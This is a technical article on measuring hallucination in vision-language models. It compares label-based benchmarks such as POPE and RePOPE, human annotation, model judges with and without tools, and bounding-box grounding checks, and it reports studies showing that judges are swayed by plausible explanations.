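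Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, while its CHAIRᵢ varied from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent across four caption prompts. The narrow F1 range is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because LLaVA answered yes to nearly every question, and a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7 however the question is worded.

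### Questions and captions catch different errors

A direct question can expose an error that doesn't appear in a caption. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 describes a man hanging clothes behind a car and doesn't mention a traffic light. When asked whether there is one, it wrongly answers yes. Questions also reveal objects that a model fails to recognize. A caption that leaves out a bench in the image may just be brief, but answering "no" to a question about the bench is an error.

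A caption check catches objects that a model mentions unprompted, including ones nobody would have thought to ask about. In another of the paper's examples, a model correctly answers that a picture of a fruit display contains no apples or oranges, but then includes both in its description.

The evidence on how often the two tests disagree is mixed. Li and colleagues found that InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects whose presence it denied, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. But when Kaul and colleagues ranked eleven models by POPE and by THRONE, the rank correlation was only 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order. Both results could be right. InstructBLIP's captions are very short, so they would rarely mention an object it had denied, while THRONE uses long descriptions, in which contradictions are more likely. A good POPE score is therefore weak evidence that a model's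 detailed descriptions are accurate.

POPE also asks about at most 12 of the 80 categories for each image. When Kaul and colleagues asked about all 80, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9 to 58.7 per cent. Much of a drop like this comes from asking about more absent objects, which produces more false positives even if the model's error rate stays the same. Suppose an image contains three of the 80 objects, and a model recognizes all three but wrongly answers yes for 5 per cent of absent objects. Its precision is about 95 per cent if it is asked about three absent objects, but about 44 per cent if it is asked about all 77. The second figure is more relevant to someone who wants a full inventory of the image.

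POPE is easy to extend because it needs only a list of objects. The full version has 27,000 questions on images from three datasets, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes and can draw on labels pooled from six datasets to write them. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE alongside a similar test built from Pascal VOC, a dataset with labels for 20 kinds of object.

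The labels don't have to come from people. Li and colleagues also built POPE questions for COCO images with SEEM, a tool that finds and names objects automatically. Replacing the human labels with SEEM's lowered MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial questions from 71.4 to 62.7.

Training can also make a score harder to interpret. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 160,000 yes/no questions made from COCO before testing it on POPE. A model trained this way can learn how COCO's labellers used words, including their mistakes, and score higher without describing images any better.

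### When the labels are wrong

COCO seemed a safe choice of reference because its labels are meant to cover all 80 categories in every image. Kaul and colleagues cite a figure of about 99 per cent for this coverage. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested the labels by having two people recheck all 500 POPE images. The two had to agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

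| Original POPE label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (same questions in all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No, all versions | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from confusing similar or related things. Labellers had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "no" labels mostly involved objects that are hard to spot, such as people behind glass or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

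Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, then scored 17 open models on both the original and the revised sets. On the random questions, false positives (yes answers about absent objects) nearly doubled for most models. Ovis2-4B went from 24 to 49, and InternVL2.5-26B from 60 to 111. They rose because some wrong answers had matched wrong labels. For example, if a model said a scooter was a motorcycle, its answer could be counted as correct under the old label but not under the new one. On the adversarial questions, false positives fell slightly for most models, because more of the objects labelled absent turned out to be present or arguable.

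The corrections also changed the ranking. These are some of the models' F1 scores, averaged over the three versions, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE | Yes answers on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) | 46.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3 (7th) | 89.8 (16th) | 52.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) | 43.7% |
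| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) | 41.2% |

The models that fell had answered yes more often than the ones that rose. The average counts for the two InternVL models show why answering yes more often had helped the models that fell.

| Model and labels | Correct yes answers | False positives | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, POPE | 1,402 | 217 | 98 |
| InternVL2.5-78B, POPE | 1,246 | 64 | 254 |
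| InternVL2.5-26B, RePOPE | 1,168 | 215 | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B, RePOPE | 1,101 | 60 | 78 |

On the original labels, the two models made almost the same number of errors, 315 and 318. F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so with error totals this close, the 26B model scored higher because it had more correct "yes" answers.

But nearly a quarter of the yes labels were wrong or ambiguous, and on those questions POPE still counted a no as an error. After these labels were corrected or removed, the 26B model's lead in correct yes answers shrank from 156 to 66, while it still had about 155 more false positives than the 78B model. Most of the 254 objects that POPE had counted as missed by the 78B model were not clear misses. With the revised labels, the 78B model had 138 errors and the 26B model had 227.

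RePOPE relies on the judgement of two people and on a sensible but optional decision to remove ambiguous questions. The corrected set also has more questions with the answer no than yes, so Neuhaus and Hein warn that its accuracy figures may be biased. Still, the original ranking was clearly fragile, since only 4.4 points separated the best and worst of the 17 models.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) had earlier fixed wrong labels in POPE and removed ambiguous cases to make POPE-R, which they describe in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*. On the random questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.8 per cent on POPE to 91.2 per cent on POPE-R. Its recall rose from 78.2 to 89.5 per cent while its precision fell from 92.1 to 89.6, the same pattern that Neuhaus and Hein found across their models.

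Lin and colleagues don't say how many labels they changed, and at least one of their corrections is debatable. They treat "TV" as the wrong label for a computer monitor. It is wrong in ordinary English, but COCO's TV category includes monitors, as Kaul and colleagues appear to note.

### Harder absent objects

Even with corrected labels, many models get over 90 per cent of both the yes and the no questions right, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. Augustin and colleagues therefore looked for absent objects that models are especially likely to report.

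Their method, DASH, searches a web collection of billions of images. It starts from either text prompts for scenes that might mislead a model or generated images optimized to make the model report an object that a separate detector doesn't find. It then retrieves similar real photographs and keeps those that cause the same error. Some of these errors are understandable, such as reporting a water cannon in pictures of fireboats, but others are stranger, such as reporting a leopard in pictures of beads.

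From these images they built a test called DASH-B. It includes 1,341 images that don't show the object in question. All of them had fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. The test also includes a similar number of images that do show the object. Here is how often four other models correctly said no when the object was absent.

| Model | POPE | DASH-B |
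|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 97.3% | 40.9% |
| Ovis2-8B | 94.9% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7%* | 76.7% |

\* Of the 77.5 per cent of images for which it gave a valid answer.

Augustin and colleagues chose these images because they were misleading, so the figures don't mean that PaliGemma2 is wrong about most absent objects in ordinary use. They do show that a model can score near-perfectly on POPE and still have serious weaknesses. All the models scored here on RePOPE, POPE-R and DASH-B date from early 2025 or before, so their results are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would do.

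Augustin and colleagues also checked 137 cases in which PaliGemma, an older model, said yes and POPE's label said no. The object was there in 25.5 per cent of them, and another 22.6 per cent were ambiguous, so almost half of these supposed hallucinations weren't clear errors. But in Neuhaus and Hein's counts for PaliGemma-3B, correcting the labels raised the total number of false positives across the three versions from 138 to 159. The corrections removed some false positives but added more that had been counted as correct answers under the old labels.

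### When labels are enough

Object labels work well for the narrow task of checking, with little effort, whether a model often reports common objects that aren't there. A developer comparing two versions of a model on thousands of images would notice a large increase in such errors, but small differences are less reliable. In the RePOPE experiment, correcting the labels changed the models' average F1 by between −0.6 and +5.5 points, so a one-point lead on the original POPE is very weak evidence that one model is better.

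Labels are also a poor reference for a full description. They can settle at most three of the 13 claims in the bus-stop answer: that there are people, a bus and a bench. They can't settle the bus's colour, the words on the sign or the number of people. COCO outlines individual objects, but where an image contains many of one kind, Kaul and colleagues rely on it only to mark at least one, so the number of outlines isn't a reliable count.

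If the budget only allows for labels, it helps to have a person recheck the images where the model and the label disagree, since these include objects the labellers overlooked, like the bicycle. The person should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because both can make the same mistake, as with the scooter that both call a motorcycle.

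## Checking each claim against the image itself

Object labels can't settle some claims, so a verifier has to check those against the image itself. The verifier can be a person, a vision-language model, or a model that gets evidence from other software.

### Asking people

An annotator should see the image at the size the model received, the full answer, and one claim at a time. The annotator can zoom in, but only on that copy, because enlarging it adds no detail the model didn't have. The annotator then chooses one of the three verdicts. An annotator can check "The bus is red" at a glance and "There are three people" by counting, but should mark "The people are late for work" as undecidable because looking longer won't settle it.

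Two people should judge every claim without knowing which model wrote the answer or how anyone else judged it. If their verdicts differ, a third person looks at the image, reads both verdicts and the reasons for them, and makes the final decision. The evaluator should also keep the original verdicts, since the rate of disagreement shows how hard the claims were to judge.

Published datasets follow parts of this procedure. To test FaithScore, Jing and colleagues hired three native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them a two-hour qualification test. Each then annotated 180 answers. The screen showed the question, the image, the answer and a list of facts that ChatGPT had extracted. The annotators could correct the list before marking each fact as a hallucination or not. Each answer took 213 seconds on average, or about 19 seconds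 per fact. At $15 to $20 an hour, each annotator cost about a dollar per answer.

*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MHaluBench, a set of claims for testing hallucination detectors. Three annotators with graduate-level qualifications labelled the claims, and a majority vote settled the uncertain cases. Their agreement was 0.82 on Fleiss's kappa, a kappa statistic for more than two annotators. The FaithScore annotators' agreement on their final scores was only 0.60.

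MHaluBench offered two labels and FaithScore used a five-point scale, so the gap doesn't show that the FaithScore annotators were worse. The FaithScore scale is based on the share of false facts in an answer. An answer gets 5 if no facts are false, 4 if fewer than a third are, 3 if between a third and a half are, 2 if more than half are, and 1 if all are. In an answer with 12 facts, three errors give a 4 and four give a 3, so a different verdict on a single fact can change the score. Fleiss's kappa in its usual form also treats a 4 and a 3 as a complete disagreement.

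Neither dataset let annotators mark a claim as unsettled by the image. Under the FaithScore instructions, annotators should mark anything absent from the image as a hallucination, but can accept some absent content as "reasonable analyses". One careful annotator could therefore accept the claim that the people at the bus stop are waiting, while another could reject it. And if both reject "They are late for work" because they had to choose an answer, their agreement isn't evidence that the photograph shows the claim to be false.

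High agreement can also hide mistakes that annotators share. Two hurried annotators could agree perfectly because both overlooked the bicycle, just as COCO's labellers overlooked people behind glass. It probably helps to have annotators zoom in and search the image before they reject a claim that something is there.

### Asking a model "true or false?"

FaithScore replaces the annotator with a vision-language model. The model receives the image and one fact, and the prompt asks, "Is this statement right according to the image?" A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so the score is an average:

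FaithScore = facts that the verifier accepts ÷ all extracted facts

The full formula also allows a weight for each fact, but Jing and colleagues set every weight to 1. Suppose the first step drops the last sentence of the bus-stop answer because it is analysis, and also drops the hedged claim about the bicycle. That leaves 11 claims. If the verifier accepts that the people are waiting and rejects only the count, the answer scores 10/11, or 0.91.

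The score also has a sentence-level version, the share of descriptive pieces that contain no false fact. The two versions can rank models differently. When Jing and colleagues tested two open models on questions about 1,000 COCO images, LLaVA scored higher than mPLUG-Owl on facts (0.84 to 0.72) but lower on pieces (0.70 to 0.73). mPLUG-Owl had more false facts, but they must have been concentrated in fewer pieces.

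The results depend on how often the verifier is right. Jing and colleagues tested seven models on 1,380 facts, taking the majority verdict of the three annotators as correct. Accuracy ranged from 67.2 per cent for LLaVA to 85.1 per cent for its successor, LLaVA-1.5. They chose LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier, even though it was also one of the six open models they were ranking, and it came first in that ranking.

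They then compared FaithScore with the annotators' five-point scores for each answer. The correlation was 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. That isn't high, but older metrics did much worse: CHAIR got 0.17, and METEOR, which compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, got −0.12. When the verifier judged the annotators' corrected facts, the correlation rose to 0.58, so some of the mismatch came from errors in splitting answers into facts. The comparison probably favours FaithScore a little, because the annotators' scores also came from counting errors in a list that ChatGPT had drafted.

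FaithScore's scores were too low. People gave LLaVA 0.77 and InstructBLIP 0.78, while FaithScore gave them 0.70 and 0.72. It ranked the two models in the same order as people did, but their scores are so close that this means little. FaithScore's result implies that 30 per cent of LLaVA's claims were false, compared with 23 per cent by human judgement.

The choice of permitted answers matters as much with a new verifier as with these old ones. One of the seven models could answer "neutral", meaning the image neither supports nor contradicts the fact, and Jing and colleagues counted that as a hallucination. The other six could only answer yes or no. An evaluator who wants the verifier to report when a fact can't be decided from the image has to include that answer in the prompt.

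A yes or no also hides how close the decision was. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so an evaluator with access to those probabilities can compare "true" with "false". One score that does this is:

h = −log(max(p_true − p_false, e))

Here p_true and p_false are the two probabilities, log is the natural logarithm, and e is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm defined when the difference is zero or negative. A higher h means the claim is more doubtful. If the verifier gives "The bus is red" 0.9 for true and 0.1 for false, the difference is 0.8 and h = 0.22. If it gives "There are three people" 0.55 and 0.45, the difference is 0.1 and h = 2.30. A plain true-or-false check would accept both claims, but the second claim's higher h is a reason to check it again.

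The score is less informative about claims that the verifier rejects. If e is 0.001, the maximum is 6.91, and a claim with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 gets that maximum, just like one with 0.01 and 0.99. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a high h whether a claim is false or the image doesn't settle it, though this doesn't matter if the goal is only to discard doubtful claims. The probabilities can also be overconfident, so the evaluator should set the cut-off using a sample of claims that people have judged.

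A model checks claims much faster than a person does. FaithScore takes about 4 seconds to check a long answer, compared with 213 for an annotator. Checking can still slow a system down if it checks everything it writes. In *A Glance Is All You Need*, Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026) compared CapMAS, a captioning system, with their own model, which writes its caption in one go. CapMAS writes several captions, splits them into claims, verifies each claim and rewrites the caption from what is left. It took about 20 times as long as their model.

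The checking didn't remove all the doubtful claims either. CapMAS's final captions contained 29.3 claims on average. When Jain and colleagues had another model judge them, it accepted only 22.3, so it rejected about a quarter of the claims that had passed the first check. Either the first verifier accepted false claims or the second rejected true ones, and only a person looking at the images could tell how often each happened.

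### Giving the judge tools

Chen and colleagues tried to improve on a model judge by giving it evidence from other software. In their system, UniHD, the judge first generates questions about each claim and selects tools that could answer them. For a claim about an athlete's uniform, UniHD uses an object detector to find "athlete" and "uniform", and generates a question about the uniform's colour. It doesn't use the text reader or web search, which aren't needed to check this claim.

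The object detector, Grounding DINO, takes object names and returns the coordinates of a box around each object it finds. The text reader, MAERec, returns the words in the image and their positions. A Google search supplies background facts. No separate tool checks colours, actions and other attributes, so the judge answers its own question about the image. The judge then receives the image, the claims and all the evidence, labels each claim as hallucinatory or not, and explains why.

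At the bus stop, the text reader would probably return BAKERY, which settles claim 11. If the detector finds two people, that is good evidence against the claim that there are three. But if it also draws a box around somebody's reflection in the shelter glass, the count comes to three and supports the model's mistake. If the judge queries the detector for a dog, the detector may return a box around the poster, which doesn't show whether there is a real dog.

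Chen and colleagues tested UniHD on MHaluBench, using early versions of Gemini and GPT-4V as judges. They compared it with the same models judging without tools, with either no worked examples or two in the prompt. These are the results for claims about images in captions and answers to questions.

| Judge | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no examples | 42.2% | 10.5% | 63.3% |
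| Gemini, two examples | 66.8% | 15.4% | 74.7% |
| Gemini with tools (UniHD) | 72.4% | 16.5% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4V, no examples | 74.2% | 23.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4V, two examples | 80.0% | 21.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4V with tools (UniHD) | 85.3% | 22.3% | 81.9% |

The tools raised each judge's accuracy by 2.7 points over the version with two examples. But the two examples had already added 11.4 points for Gemini and 4.2 for GPT-4V. An evaluator should probably spend a few hours improving the prompt before building a system with a detector, a text reader and a search engine.

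A newer experiment shows how much examples in the prompt can change a judge's verdicts. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) used two models to judge 8,386 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair was supposed to be more faithful to the image. A pair passed if either judge approved it. With instructions alone, the judges rejected 568 pairs. With two short text examples added, one of an approval and one of a rejection, they rejected 1,254. No person checked a sample, so we don't know which prompt gave better verdicts. The judges compared whole answers, not single claims, but I would expect verdicts on single claims to be just as sensitive to the prompt. This sensitivity is a good reason to keep the prompt fixed when comparing models.

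An accuracy of 82 per cent can also mislead, because the published rates imply that about 55 per cent of these MHaluBench claims, which come from older open models that hallucinated a lot, are false. If a newer model made 1,000 claims, only 100 of them false, and GPT-4V with tools kept the error rates in the table, it would catch 85 of the false claims but also flag 200 of the 900 true ones. The newer model would appear to have made 285 errors instead of 100, and 70 per cent of the flags would be false alarms.

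The flags are still useful as a list of claims for a person to recheck. Rechecking the 285 flagged claims at 19 seconds each takes an hour and a half, compared with more than five hours for all 1,000, and finds 85 of the 100 errors. The person should also check a random sample of the accepted claims to estimate how many errors the judge missed.

The tools helped most with misread text and wrong background facts, where the judge alone was weak. They made little difference to attributes, presumably because the judge's only source for those was its own answers. Chen and colleagues also describe two ways the system fails. Sometimes a tool returns wrong or useless evidence and the judge accepts it. In other cases the tool is right, but the judge's first verdict does not change.

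### Marking the exact words

All these checks start from a list of claims. A verifier can instead read the whole description and mark the words that are wrong. If a model describes an open cupboard "revealing several books" and the cupboard contains boxes, the only wrong word is "books".

Wada and colleagues collected labels of this kind in a dataset called VisionHall. Twelve models wrote 6,854 descriptions of 4,759 images, and 211 annotators on a crowdsourcing platform marked the false words and gave each error one of six types. The errors are short, averaging 1.2 words for a wrong number, 1.5 for a wrong object and 3 for a mistake about a named person or place.

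The ZINA system works in two steps. First, one model lists the suspicious words and the type of each error. A simple program then tags those words, and a second model judges in context whether each tag belongs there. Both models are given the image and a long human-written description of it. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as in POPE. To score well, a system has to find the right words and name the right type of error.

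| System | F1 on VisionHall |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o without the image | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 |
| ZINA without its second step | 21.9 |
| ZINA | 45.2 |

The two GPT-4o rows show that removing the image lowered its score by only 2.4 points, so most of its performance must have come from comparing the description with the human one. A model given both an image and a good text about it may check mostly against the text. An evaluator can test for this by running the judge once without the image.

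Even ZINA's 45.2 is low compared with the UniHD results, but its task is harder. ZINA has to find a few wrong words among the correct ones, while a judge that receives one claim only has to accept or reject it. On MHaluBench, where each system only had to judge whether a given segment of an answer contained an error, ZINA was right 88.1 per cent of the time and UniHD 84.6. ZINA's better performance when given a segment to judge is a decent argument for splitting the answer first. Wada and colleagues also report that ZINA often misses errors, possibly because its second model discards too many tags.

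### Comparing with a human description first

A judge can also use a human description to find what to check, then decide by looking at the image. *ClaimDiff-RL* does this with 160 images that people had described. A model judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, first compares the tested model's text with the human description and lists contradictions, claims found only in the model's text, and facts found only in the human description. It then checks the contradictions and the model's extra claims against the image. A claim counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it.

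Suppose somebody describes the bus-stop photograph as "Two people stand at a bus stop next to a red bus. There is an empty bench." The check would go like this.

| Claim in the model's answer | First stage | Second stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are three people | Contradiction | The image shows two | Hallucination |
| A poster shows a dog | Extra claim | The poster is there | No penalty |
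| A shop sign reads BAKERY | Extra claim | The sign is there | No penalty |
| The people are late for work | Extra claim | The image doesn't settle it | No penalty |

If the evaluator treated the human description as complete, the poster and the sign would count as errors, and a model would score better by mentioning fewer details. The second stage prevents this by checking the photograph for details missing from the description. It also catches mistakes in the description. If the description had called the bus blue, the judge would find a contradiction, check the photograph and mark the model's claim correct.

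The protection doesn't seem to cover omissions, since the second stage checks only contradictions and extra claims. If the human had described a litter bin that wasn't there, the model could lose credit for not mentioning it.

The judge found fewer errors when it had no human description to compare with the model's. On the same model's descriptions, it found 0.97 hallucinations per image instead of 1.52, and at least one hallucination in 77 of the images instead of 111. It also found fewer omissions, 0.44 per image instead of 0.80. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the judge having fewer points of comparison. Some of the extra errors found with the human description could have been false alarms, but an audit suggests that most weren't. Three experts checked about 300 of the judge's labels from the test with human descriptions and found 87 per cent of them correct.

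That 87 per cent is one of the better recent figures for a model judge, but the audit covered only errors and omissions that the judge reported, so it can't show how many the judge missed. The experts also saw each label before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The researchers used a similar check to train a captioning model, with descriptions written by Gemini instead of humans. For comparison, they trained models on a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole description. Those models hallucinated less, but partly by writing shorter descriptions and leaving more out. On a separate captioning benchmark, the F1 score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge gave one overall score without a reference, but rose to 49.8 when the reward came from individual differences.

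Even with the claim-by-claim reward, penalizing serious errors more heavily reduced hallucinations from 2.18 to 1.32 per description but raised omissions from 0.49 to 0.92. A single overall score would have hidden this trade-off. The training prompt counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite statement, so "There may be a bicycle" could lose credit if the bicycle is easy to see.

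### Where a person is still needed

The 87 per cent figure doesn't show which kinds of claim the judge gets wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* provides some indirect evidence, because it also tested the judge's own descriptions on the captioning benchmark.

| What Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to describe | F1 |
|---|---|
| Text in the image | 96.8 |
| Kinds of object | 83.3 |
| Colour | 72.8 |
| Spatial relations | 62.8 |
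| Number of objects | 48.5 |

These scores also fall when a description leaves something out, so they don't measure how accurately the model would judge a single claim. It is easier to check "There are two people" than to think of counting them. Still, a model that often gets counts and positions wrong in its own descriptions is a doubtful judge of other models' counts and positions. If the budget only allows a person to check some of the claims, claims about counts and positions are sensible ones to start with. Text is probably safer to leave to the model, as long as the letters are large enough to read at the image size it receives.

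The report on this method also lists small objects, ambiguous text and subjective descriptions of style among the likely sources of wrong verdicts. A second human opinion may not help much with subjective descriptions either, because the two people may disagree.

### Asking where the evidence is

A verdict is easier to trust if it comes with a location. The evaluator can ask the answering model to draw a box around whatever supports its claim, and compare that box with one that a person has drawn. The usual measure is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

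IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a person draws a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high around someone at the bus stop, and the model's box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 75 × 200 = 15,000 square pixels. Each box covers 20,000, so together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000, and the IoU is 15,000 ÷ 25,000 = 0.6. Evaluators often accept anything above 0.5, so this box would pass that threshold.

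The same threshold is much stricter for small objects. After the stronger reduction in the earlier example, the bicycle is about 38 pixels wide. If the model's box is the right size but 14 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is only 24 ÷ 52, or 0.46, and it fails. For a bus 600 pixels wide, the same 14-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.95. With small objects, it may be better to check whether the centre of the model's box falls inside the marked one.

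Both boxes also have to use the same scale. If the service shrank the photograph from 3,840 to 1,456 pixels wide and the model gives coordinates for the smaller version, the evaluator must multiply them by about 2.64 before comparing them with a box on the original. Otherwise a correct box will appear to be in the wrong place.

A location check can expose a right answer based on the wrong object. If the model correctly writes that there are people at the bus stop but draws its only box around a reflection in the glass, the box marks the wrong evidence. Boxes can also help explain a wrong answer. If the model counts three people and the evaluator asks it to mark them, it might mark the two real ones and the reflection, showing that it had counted the reflection as a person.

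The layer test by Sai Teja and colleagues is a close relative of this check, with layers of the image in place of boxes.

To find out whether the answer "red bus" depended on the bus, the evaluator has to remove or change the bus in the image and ask again. The box the model gives isn't enough evidence, because a model that guessed the answer could still find the bus when asked, and a model that gives a wrong box may only be bad at giving coordinates.

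Some claims can't be matched to a single region of the image. "The dog poster is on the shelter" needs one box for the poster and another for the shelter, and a count needs a box for every object counted. "There are no cars" concerns the whole photograph, so the evaluator has to search all of it.

The evaluator can also ask the verifier for a box, which tests the verdict rather than the answering model and can save a lot of time. If a model judge accepts the claim about the bakery and marks the sign, a person can confirm the verdict by looking at one small part of the photograph. If the judge accepts the claim that there are three people but can mark only two, the person knows to check that verdict first.

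## How far a model judge can be trusted

A model judge is fast, but it is also a vision-language model, so it can make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Some shared mistakes start with the image. If both models receive a shrunken copy of the bus-stop photograph, both may take the same reflection for a person. Other shared mistakes come from language. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a model invented a fork in its caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork." A classifier that used only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, but a language model predicting the caption's last word suggested "fork", "spoon" or "bowl". A judge that learned from similar text may accept the fork for the same reason the first model wrote it.

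Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They built JUPE, a benchmark for model judges, mostly from answers by GPT-5.4 mini. They also had some of the judges check answers by Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the share of each model's wrong answers that four commercial judges rejected.

| Judge | Wrong answers by GPT-5.4 mini | Wrong answers by Gemini 3 Flash |
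|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 42.0% |

Each judge was more lenient towards the model from its own company. The two columns cover different answers, and the second has only 50 wrong ones, so the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable. But if one set were simply harder to judge, all four judges should have done worse on it, and they didn't. Four open judges showed no consistent pattern. On this evidence, it seems sensible to choose a judge from a different developer than the model being tested.

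Even so, a model can sometimes catch its own inventions. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), a paper about training a judge, cites a 2025 study by Han and others in which models denied the presence of objects they had invented in long captions. The description matches *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), although *MJ1*'s reference list gives a different title. In one of the study's examples, LLaVA-1.5 invents a potted plant when describing a living room, but denies that it is there when asked.

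Han and colleagues suggest that a long caption gives a model more room to follow familiar patterns of language, while a short question directs it to one fact. They turned the claims in captions into yes/no questions and checked 100 answers by hand for each of two models, one of which was LLaVA-1.5.

| What the question was about | "No" answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
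| Whether an object is there | 94% | 97% |
| Attributes, including counts and actions | 80% | 82% |
| Relations between objects | 77% | 74% |

These percentages are rough because they come from only 100 questions split six ways. They also don't show what share of the inventions the questions caught. But when Han and colleagues used the model's short answers to train it, its hallucination rate on a separate benchmark fell from 36.4 to 10.3 per cent, so the answers must have contained useful information. A judge from the same family is therefore better than nothing if it gets one short question at a time, especially about whether an object is in the image.

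### A wrong answer with a good explanation

A judge often reads much more than one short question, because many models explain their answers. Suppose a model is asked how many people are at the bus stop and wrongly answers "three", adding that one is beside the bench, one is near the bus and one is behind the glass. The explanation sounds like evidence, but it only repeats the mistake in more detail.

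JUPE measures how much such explanations affect a judge. It has 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. The main results come from 180 of them, of which GPT-5.4 mini answered 96 wrong and 84 right. Fourteen models judged these answers while looking at the images. For each answer, Cai and colleagues changed only the explanation. The judge saw no explanation, a plain justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote after answering, or the reasoning trace it wrote while answering.

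Each judge rated each answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct", and either of the first two counted as a rejection. The *correct rejection rate* (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and the *incorrect rejection rate* (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. A good judge has a high CRR and a low IRR. Here are the averages for the 14 judges.

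| What came with the answer | CRR | IRR |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |

The judges missed more than half of the wrong answers even when the answers came without an explanation, and about 70 per cent when they came with one. When a judge had rated a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer more than a third of the time.

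Added text seems to make a judge more lenient only when it supports the answer being judged. The judges rejected slightly more answers with a generic paragraph containing nothing specific about the image than with no explanation. With an explanation borrowed from a different question, they rejected 74.5 per cent of the wrong answers, but also 54.0 per cent of the right ones.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 58.3 per cent to between 56.4 and 56.7. The judges accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would not notice that the judges were catching far fewer errors.

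### More lenient, or worse at telling the difference?

Cai and colleagues separate these two possibilities with measures from signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying yes/no decisions:

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = (z(CRR) + z(IRR)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. The first statistic, d′, measures how well a judge tells wrong answers from right ones, and is zero if the judge rejects both equally often. The second, c, measures how readily the judge rejects answers, whether right or wrong, and is lower for a more lenient judge.

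Calculated from the average rates in the table, c falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain explanation, and d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues instead calculated both measures for each judge and then averaged the changes. On average, c fell by 0.39 with plain explanations and by 0.45 with reasoning traces, so both made the judges more lenient. The average d′ rose by 0.04 and 0.09 respectively, changes too small to distinguish from zero, so neither clearly changed how well the judges could tell right from wrong.

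The judges did use the images. When Cai and colleagues gave 11 of them a blank image and no explanation, the gap between CRR and IRR shrank from 16.7 points to 5.6. But when given a blank image and a plain explanation, these judges still accepted about two thirds of the answers.

### Exceptions, and how the questions were chosen

The effect of explanations varied widely between judges. Explanations lowered the CRR by about 20 points on average for the eight open judges, and by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six commercial judges. The CRR rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

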